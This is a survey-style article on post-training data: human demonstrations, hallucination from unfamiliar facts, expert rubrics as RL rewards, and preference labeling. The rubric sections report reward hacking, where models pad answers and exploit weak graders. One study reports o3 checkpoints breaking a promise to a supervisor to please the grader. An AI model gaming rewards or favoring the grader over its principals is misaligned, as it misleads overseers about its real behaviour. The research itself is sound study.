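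Letting writers look things up makes their answers more accurate, but it may make the model trained on them less accurate. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), a pretrained model wrote one set of answers from memory and a second set with the help of retrieved documents. The model trained on the second set was less factual than the one trained on the first, possibly because the documents introduced facts it hadn't learned.

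Reviewers can also harm a dataset by discarding too many answers. The Llama 3 team had an earlier model grade coding answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed so many of the hard prompts. The team then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Human reviewers who reject every flawed answer could skew a dataset in the same way. The choice of vendor also made a marked difference to Llama 2's performance.

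### Does fine-tuning mainly teach style?

LIMA became the standard argument for collecting a few carefully written demonstrations instead of many. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In separate tests on a smaller model, filtering the training examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using more varied prompts also helped, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

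ChatGPT graded the smaller model's test answers, and people or GPT-4 compared LIMA with its rivals. All of these judges might reward a confident style, even when the answers are wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The model trained on mathematics solved far more test problems, but GPT-4o preferred the other model's answers, many of which were wrong.

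Later work supports only a narrower claim, that a thousand good demonstrations can establish a format and a tone. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), follow-up studies found that much of the difference between pretrained and tuned models is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but reasoning may not be so superficial. The demonstrations can't replace examples of the specific skill a laboratory wants, and Zhou and colleagues warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

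### How unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination

A labeler may write an answer containing a fact that they know but the model never learned in pretraining. To reproduce the answer, the model has to give a high probability to a statement it has no basis for. This trains it to make confident claims without support, so it may hallucinate on other questions, presenting falsehoods as fact.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this with short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S model. They first asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different kinds of facts, and tested it on other questions. The table shows its accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

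| Facts used for training | Stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known (most likely answer always right) | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known (most likely answer sometimes right) | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it answered only 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% with early stopping. Across all their training mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues could predict accuracy fairly well with a simple formula:

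accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set, so learning unknown facts lowered accuracy about as much as learning known ones raised it. But the model was slow to learn unknown facts, and with early stopping they did almost no harm. Meta went through Llama 2's demonstrations only twice, while OpenAI went through InstructGPT's 16 times. The extra passes would give unknown facts more chance to do harm, but models learn at different speeds, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to the risk.

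These results are also evidence against the strong form of LIMA's hypothesis. Training on facts the model recalled inconsistently gave better results than training on facts it recalled perfectly, so the choice of examples affected both the model's style and how well it used its knowledge.

### Newer evidence and a dispute about the cause

Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and one-line answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In its main experiment, accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the model trained only on known facts.

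Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a learned habit of guessing explains why models get old facts wrong after learning new ones. To test this, they taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The models had no basis for either kind of fact, so a habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. After training on a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes. They conclude that new facts mostly interfere with the model's memory of similar old ones.

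That explains why a model fails questions it used to answer correctly, but not what it does with questions it could never answer. For those, there is evidence for the original account. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split crowd workers' answers into separate claims and tested whether the pretrained model Qwen3-4B could recall each one. It could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. They then built training sets that each had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and differed only in which of these claims the answers kept. They asked each trained model for 500 biographies.

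| Known claims, as a share of those kept | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. This is consistent with the idea that answers full of unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Both explanations could be right, since interference damages old knowledge, while a habit of answering affects what the model does when it has no knowledge to draw on.

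This caution has a drawback, since the most reliable model in the table also stated the fewest correct facts. Removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may not help much, because the model trained on an even mixture was hardly more reliable than the one trained only on unknown claims.

Demonstrations may do the most harm when their subject is entirely new to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. Accuracy on one type of fact, such as what each person had studied, fell by more than half when every fact of that type was new. The same number of new facts did less damage if the training data still included some known facts of that type. Adding a little familiar material near the end of training also helped. A laboratory that commissions demonstrations in an obscure specialty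 should probably include some basic questions from the same field.

The model may not even learn the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model could recall nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

Laboratories can also change the training instead of the data. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. In a test on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

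### Rewriting one expert's answer

Suppose a pharmacist writes a demonstration explaining why some medicines carry a warning about grapefruit. The answer says that grapefruit blocks an enzyme that breaks the medicine down, so more of it reaches the blood. It then cites an obscure trial, invented for this example, in which the level of one drug tripled in 9 of 14 patients. The laboratory questions its pretrained model in several ways and finds that it knows about the enzyme but not the trial. It could rewrite the task in three ways:

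- It could ask the pharmacist to leave out the trial. The answer still explains the warning, and every claim in it is one the model can support. Becker and colleagues automated this approach, and the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model also refused about half of the biographies and some harmless requests for creative writing.
- It could put a summary of the trial in the prompt and have the pharmacist answer from it. The model then practices using a document it has been given, and doesn't have to produce the figures from memory. This suits a product that searches for sources before answering.
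- It could change the question to ask for the trial's result, and have the pharmacist write that the assistant doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tried this by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Over all the questions, it was right about 36% of the time instead of 43%, and wrong about 22% of the time instead of 57%.

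For medical advice, the third result looks like a good trade. For a quiz game it might not be.

The pharmacist can't choose between these options alone, because only the laboratory can find out what its model has learned. The right choice may also change with the next model, whose training data might cover the trial. Becker and colleagues consider their own method of checking claims too expensive for large datasets. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

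### How much of this writing developers still use

Leading laboratories don't seem to have published how many human-written answers they used for any model released in 2025 or 2026. Llama 3 is the best-documented large model on this point, and Meta says only that its supervised fine-tuning used "small amounts of human-curated data". Linguists and native speakers contributed 2.4% of the multilingual data, mostly open-ended prompts. For code, Meta turned to model-written examples because they cost less and didn't depend on labelers' expertise.

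*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open model with one version fine-tuned only on instructions produced by people, to show that a developer could do without another company's model. That version did worse on some benchmarks than one whose data included examples written by ChatGPT.

Lambert describes the same shift across the field. At first, developers relied heavily on carefully written human answers, but now they mostly pay people to write prompts or to work on tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

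## Asking experts for grading criteria and test tasks

For tasks that are still difficult for the best models, laboratories often pay professionals to write grading criteria. Software can automatically check much of the work in programming and mathematics, but it can't determine whether a legal memo is sound or medical advice is safe.

When there is no ready-made way to check answers to a prompt, an expert can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. The expert writes it once, and a second language model, the grader, can then use it to score every answer the model writes to that prompt during training. This avoids part of the problem with old preference comparisons, because the same criteria apply to the model's latest answers.

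### What the experts write

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in this business for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined a project at the data vendor Mercor where hundreds of people invented requests that a user might send to a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Elsewhere, people graded rubrics or wrote out the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step.

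Some laboratories want rubrics only for requests their model can't yet handle. Vendors then ask for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. One worker told Dzieza that these are much harder to write than they sound. Models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve advanced physics problems but tell a traveler to change between two train lines that never meet.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. Answer A says this in two sentences and advises against ibuprofen. Answer B gives the same advice at greater length and suggests asking about paracetamol, but adds that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk of bleeding, which is false. A pharmacist might grade them with this rubric:

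| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller to ask about | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false claim about either medicine | −4 | No | Yes |

A common way to turn this into a reward is

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

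A gets 8/10 and B gets (10 − 4)/10, so A wins. But the order depends on what the pharmacist thought to include:

| Rubric | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Without the criterion about false claims | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| With 4 extra points for listing signs of bleeding, which only B does | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which scores each answer by subtracting its group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only A and B, A gets +1 and B gets −1 under the original rubric, and the scores swap under either altered rubric. One missing or extra line therefore makes training reinforce the false claim as strongly as it would otherwise have discouraged it. Real groups usually have 8 or 16 answers, so a single reversal has less influence.

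Partial credit is also useful in GRPO. If a grader only passes or fails each answer, and the model passes 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers in a group fail (0.9⁸). Their rewards are then identical, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Rewards differed within 44% of groups when the reward combined a rubric with a graded measure of the search results, compared with 6.5% when it was pass-or-fail. Search results improved by up to about 6%, although the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rubric.

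### HealthBench

The best-known collection of expert criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it has 5,000 health conversations. The physicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria on matters such as when to send someone to an emergency room, when to ask for more information, and how to respond when the facts are uncertain. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but researchers have since used its criteria for training too.

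GPT-4.1 does all of HealthBench's grading, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that OpenAI checked it against physicians afterwards. Later studies suggest that strong models apply criteria about as consistently as people do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, within the range reported for human experts grading the same answers. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of AI-written rubrics, reports agreement (kappa) of 0.74 to 0.80 between people and its larger graders. This agreement is good for a test but may not be enough for training, because optimization favors whatever answers the grader wrongly accepts.

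### Does training on rubrics work?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with simpler rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs, the grader read the whole list of criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than a weighted sum of separate scores for each criterion.

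| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points over an unguided grader. A reference answer alone raised it by 7.8 points, so much of the benefit came from telling the grader what a good answer contains, whether as a rubric or a reference answer.

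HealthBench also favors models trained on rubrics, because it grades answers with the same sort of criteria. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. On it, training on AI-written science rubrics beat training on unguided scores by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with the 31% that Gunjal and colleagues report for HealthBench in their main experiment.

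Gunjal and colleagues' results show that training a model with a grader works better when the grader has a rubric. They didn't compare this method with a reward model trained on people's preference comparisons, though they argue that such reward models pick up on length, formatting and labelers' biases. Their results therefore don't show whether a laboratory should spend its money on rubrics or on comparisons.

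### Experts' rubrics and AI-written ones

The last two rows of the table show that a model that had seen a reference answer wrote criteria that worked about as well as the physicians' own. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to show that the AI-written rubrics were better, but a laboratory could reasonably ask experts for one good answer per prompt and have a model derive the criteria from it. The AI-written rubrics did worse without reference answers, so expert knowledge was still needed.

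Researchers in 2026 mostly compared expert-written and AI-written rubrics directly and did not train models on both. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for computer tasks on a five-point scale. Expert-designed rubrics got 4.5 for completeness and AI-written ones 4.1, while a fixed generic rubric got 1.6. The AI-written rubrics sometimes missed unusual problems, such as a website that limits how often a program can send requests. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI-written rubrics for HealthBench shared little wording with the physicians' rubrics and were only moderately similar in meaning.

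In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model write several rubrics, keep the one that best separated good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. Scores under these rubrics agreed with scores under expert rubrics 9% better than scores under the best rival method's rubrics did. Training a model on these rubrics also beat training on a rival's AI-written rubrics by 4.5% on HealthBench. The researchers did not train a model on the experts' rubrics, which is the comparison a buyer would most want, although they had the means to do so as employees of Handshake AI, a data vendor.

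A laboratory can also get more use out of experts' grading criteria by generalizing them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed physicians' criteria from one part of HealthBench into 29 general ones that can apply to new prompts. But Gunjal and colleagues found that a single generic list for every prompt worked worse than rubrics written for each one.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

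The reversal in the warfarin example also happens in real training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical prompts using AI-written rubrics and a strong grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't have it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

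The likely reason is that these rubrics mostly reward mentioning things. Criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the grader to verify a claim or check that something was absent. During training, the model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. It also wrote longer answers with more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

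Hiring experts might not solve this, because physicians' criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include. Criteria of this kind carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench. An expert can list in a few minutes the facts an answer needs, but can't list every way an answer might mislead someone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies another cause, which is that a weighted sum lets easy points make up for a serious failure. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case,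 one of which is that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care.

The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A laboratory could run this check cheaply on a new batch of rubrics.

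The trained model's answers were four times as long, but length seems to be more a symptom of the problem than the cause, because cutting them by 42% didn't improve their score on the separate criteria. The damage also depends on the subject. Two graders without rubrics preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both overwhelmingly preferred the trained one in creative and other writing, where covering more points may do less harm.

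Some failures come from the grader rather than the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied as a model trained. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or crediting a claim the answer never made. In the warfarin example, such a grader might accept "these medicines can interact" as an explanation of the bleeding risk.

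Both studies used language models to judge the trained models' answers, so it would be worth having clinicians repeat the comparison. However, the judges came from several companies, and their verdicts in medicine mostly agreed.

### Learning to favor the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning to exploit particular criteria. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

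The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
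|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, and the late version sided with the grader far more often. Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users and developers.

The invented documents in the experiment described a grader that used automatic checks rather than a rubric, but the result suggests a limit to what better criteria can achieve. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the laboratory wants, a model that tries to do good work and a model that tries to please the grader behave identically. An expert who improves the rubric improves how both behave in training, but the laboratory still can't tell from the scores which one it has. The difference could matter once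 the model does work that nobody grades.

### Possible repairs

Adding more negative criteria has not helped so far, though it seems the natural remedy. In *RubricHub*, a model trained only on positive criteria scored 66.2 on HealthBench, and one trained with penalties as well scored 63.2. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without negative criteria. In both cases language models wrote the negative criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that anticipating serious mistakes takes human experience. HealthBench is also a poor test of penalties, because most of the weight in its own grading rewards what a response includes. Laboratories could use data they already buy to find out whether expert-written penalties would do better.

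*Scoring Higher* instead kept the criteria and changed how it scores them. It sorted each rubric into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. An answer also loses a group's credit if it meets that group's canceling condition, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose the pharmacist puts the advice, the explanation and the absence of false claims in one group worth 12 points, and the safer painkiller and the signs of bleeding in a second group worth 6. Answer A then gets 12/18 and B gets 6/18, so listing signs of bleeding no longer makes up for the false claim.

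In training, this raised the score on the separate physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the grader read the original list and give one overall score recovered about as much, nearly 40% of the lost score.

Other researchers change the criteria as training proceeds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of them at each step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) accounts for each criterion's difficulty, and its models' typical answers were 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than those from ordinary rubric training. Keeping some expert criteria out of training altogether is probably more useful for catching problems, because a set like that revealed the fall from 54.1 to 26.0.

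Experts can also audit a rubric before a model trains on it. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into four criteria. They also checked the grader's scores against experts' judgments. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarize medical research, describes a more thorough review that had not yet taken place when the paper appeared in November. Physicians will mark every criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure, and settle their disagreements in writing. Mahmoud and colleagues saw models exploit a weak grader more as training went on, so it makes sense to repeat an audit later, using the trained model's answers.

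### Practice environments

Much professional work takes more than one request and one answer, so AI labs also pay for simulated workplaces, where a model has to find information and act on it. Dzieza describes teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers who role-play a real team, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents about an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should start building data centers. A second team uses this material to devise tasks that the model fails, and writes an ideal answer and a rubric for each.

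Environments have an advantage for grading because a program can check some of what the model did. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test in which models work with electronic health records on 100 cases across 21 specialties. Its 670 checkpoints combine automatic checks of the records with rubrics for reasoning and documentation. If a model claims to have ordered a blood test, the program can look for the order, so a false claim fails however well it is written. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers got better results by training with both automatically checked rewards and rubric rewards than with either alone.

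The supply of such tasks is uneven across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage in 29 current tests. Mercor sells this kind of work, and it says that including so few tests makes coverage look lower than it is. The differences between occupations are more informative than the total. The tests cover many of the tasks that lawyers do, but almost none of those that legal secretaries and court clerks do.

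## Asking people to compare answers

A rubric works when somebody can say in advance what a good answer needs. Few people could do that for a joke or a condolence note, but most can read two attempts and say which they like better. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for rewards that nobody can write down precisely. The laboratory still has to design the question it asks labelers, and even small choices, such as whether to allow a tie, affect what the reward model learns.

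### Rating one answer or comparing two

A labeler can rate each answer separately, perhaps from 1 to 7, or compare two answers and choose one. Two low ratings show that both answers are bad, which would not be clear from a choice alone. But a labeler may be able to choose between two answers even when the difference is too small to change their ratings.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether the two methods pick the same winners. People rated answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and separately chose between pairs of them, with ties allowed. These were the results for 500 pairs:

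| Ratings and choices gave | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same winner, or a tie both times | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers describe this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but in most of those cases one method gave a tie. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from ordinary differences between people. The researchers also compared a fourth labeler's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but switching methods seems to change the labels about as much as switching labelers does.

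The method also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Bansal, Dang and Grover had too few human labels to train reward models, so they used ratings or choices from GPT-3.5 instead. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from OpenAI's DaVinci003. The table shows how much the win rate rose compared with unselected Alpaca answers.

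| Reward model trained on | When people judged by choosing | When people judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

A laboratory that both trains and tests with choices could therefore overestimate its progress.

For a dataset that preceded HelpSteer3, NVIDIA had labelers score two answers and then compare them (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. The best model trained only on comparisons got 92.7%, one trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0%, and one trained on the scores first and then the comparisons got 93.7%.

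Using both scores and comparisons brings a small gain, which makes sense because labelers consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time when two answers had the same helpfulness score. A person who has already read both answers closely enough to score them can add a comparison in a few seconds.

### Ties and degrees of preference

People called 30.9% of the Alpaca pairs equal. NVIDIA's labelers couldn't call a pair equal, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder at small differences. The labelers had to rate one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, unless both were too poor to compare. Their ratings still averaged out to no preference on 22% of the pairs, which the team discarded.

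The team could identify these near-ties because it collected three to five judgments of each pair. When only one labeler judges each pair, as was mostly the case for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forced choice always produces a winner, and researchers can't tell which winners were picked by chance.

Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, and dropped another 10% of pairs because even those three were far apart. This raised agreement (kappa) from 0.49 to 0.88. Deleting disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so 0.49 is the better guide to how hard people found the task.

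Developers often discard ties because the usual loss needs a winner. It doesn't have to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a form of the loss that counts "no preference" as half a win for each side. If p is the predicted chance that a labeler picks answer A, the loss for a tie is

−½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where the two rewards are equal. Keeping a tie between a long answer and a short one is therefore useful, because it trains the reward model to give no extra reward for the added length.

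Developers also often discard how strongly labelers prefer an answer. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses only which answer won, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label. Wang and colleagues compared this with two methods that keep the strength of preference. In the table, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", Δ is the winning answer's reward minus the losing answer's, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeler's choice.

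| Loss | Effect of a "much better" label | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| −ln σ(Δ) | Same as "slightly better" | 91.5% |
| −ln σ(Δ − m) | Demands a wider reward gap | 91.5% |
| −m ln σ(Δ) | Counts three times | 92.7% |

Reducing the judgments to a binary label therefore gave a score 1.2 points below the best alternative. But the finished language models barely differed. After DPO with the first and third losses, they scored 52.8 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Ali and colleagues found a larger advantage for five-point ratings over yes-or-no ones, though they made their yes-or-no labels by merging five-point ratings. Recording the degree takes almost no extra effort, so it seems worth doing even if the benefit is often slight.

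### Separate scores and written reasons

According to the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a single reward has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the labeler's culture and the effects of the interface. Asking about each quality separately is one way to separate some of these factors. NVIDIA's labelers scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five scores got 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly less than the 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness alone.

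The extra scores can still help the laboratory find problems. If labelers often prefer the answer they scored as less correct, the laboratory knows that something other than correctness is deciding their choices, which a single verdict would not show. Dai and colleagues found that people agree more about helpfulness and safety when they judge them separately, which is another reason to ask for separate scores.

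Labelers' written reasons seem even more informative, but training on them has not improved results so far. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out a labeler's reasons and then name the better answer, and it scored 88.1%. A model trained to name the better answer without giving reasons scored 90.0%. The dataset had only about 6,600 pairs and labelers wrote their reasons freely, so a larger or more structured dataset might work better.

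People's stated reasons may also differ from what made them choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They did not notice 91% of these swaps.

Participants' explanations often matched the reply they had not chosen. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a different reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

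This makes a fluent explanation weak evidence that the labeler had that reason in mind when choosing. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants saw only one answer on that page and may have trusted the heading over their memory. Wu proposes, but did not test, having labelers state their criteria before they choose, which would at least rule out reasons invented afterwards.

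### What "better" refers to

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training people or rewording the question changes their judgments. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and got 50 points for reaching its destination. A route that detoured for a coin could therefore have more points so far than one that headed straight for the destination, even though heading straight was the better decision.

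Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people slightly more likely to choose by counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted people toward a different one.

Training people to calculate a standard worked better, at least in the game they had trained on. In a new game, people trained to count points still did so, while those trained to assess decisions chose much as untrained people did. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation had tired the people trained to assess decisions. But untrained people already leaned toward judging decisions, so that training also had less to change.

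Reward functions learned from the influenced choices usually led to better play, but training people to count points made the learned reward worse in the original game. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the study used a grid instead of text, so its results don't show which wording a laboratory should use. They are still a reason to try several wordings before buying a large dataset.

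The difference between outcomes and decisions matters most in conversations with several turns. Suppose a user asks for flights to Portland. One model lists flights to Portland, Oregon, and another asks whether the user means Oregon or Maine. The list gives the user more right away, but asking may be the better decision. A labeler who sees only the next reply has to guess how the conversation would continue. Labelers could instead compare two whole conversations and judge where each led, but they would have much more to read. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were not aware of any widespread use of multi-turn comparisons in training.

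### Whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge

People who write a prompt know what they wanted from it. Meta's labelers for Llama 2 and Anthropic's crowd workers judged answers to their own prompts, while OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to customers' prompts and had to infer what the customers wanted.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three new people judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The new judges agreed with the original choice 59% of the time. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.25, which means two of them would make the same choice a little over 62% of the time if both options were equally common.

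Outsiders agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with the authors. The gap should have been much larger if authors had known something important that outsiders couldn't see, so the author's knowledge may add little for everyday requests. But both agreement rates are so low that careless judgments could be hiding a difference. The author's knowledge would probably matter more for a request like "make this sound more like me".

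### How labelers read

De Langis and colleagues also recorded what people read. They blurred the text, and participants revealed the words by moving the mouse over them. Each of the 300 participants earned a fixed $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so reading less raised their hourly pay.

The labelers skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they later rejected. This is often sensible, since the first sentence may be enough to show that an answer is bad. But the earlier reply about warfarin gave good advice and then added a false claim about taking ibuprofen with food. A labeler who stopped before that claim would have good reason to prefer that reply, even though it was the more dangerous one.

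People who agreed had read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But agreement is a poor test of this, because labelers who all stop reading before an error will also agree. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the end of each answer, but did not measure whether this helps.

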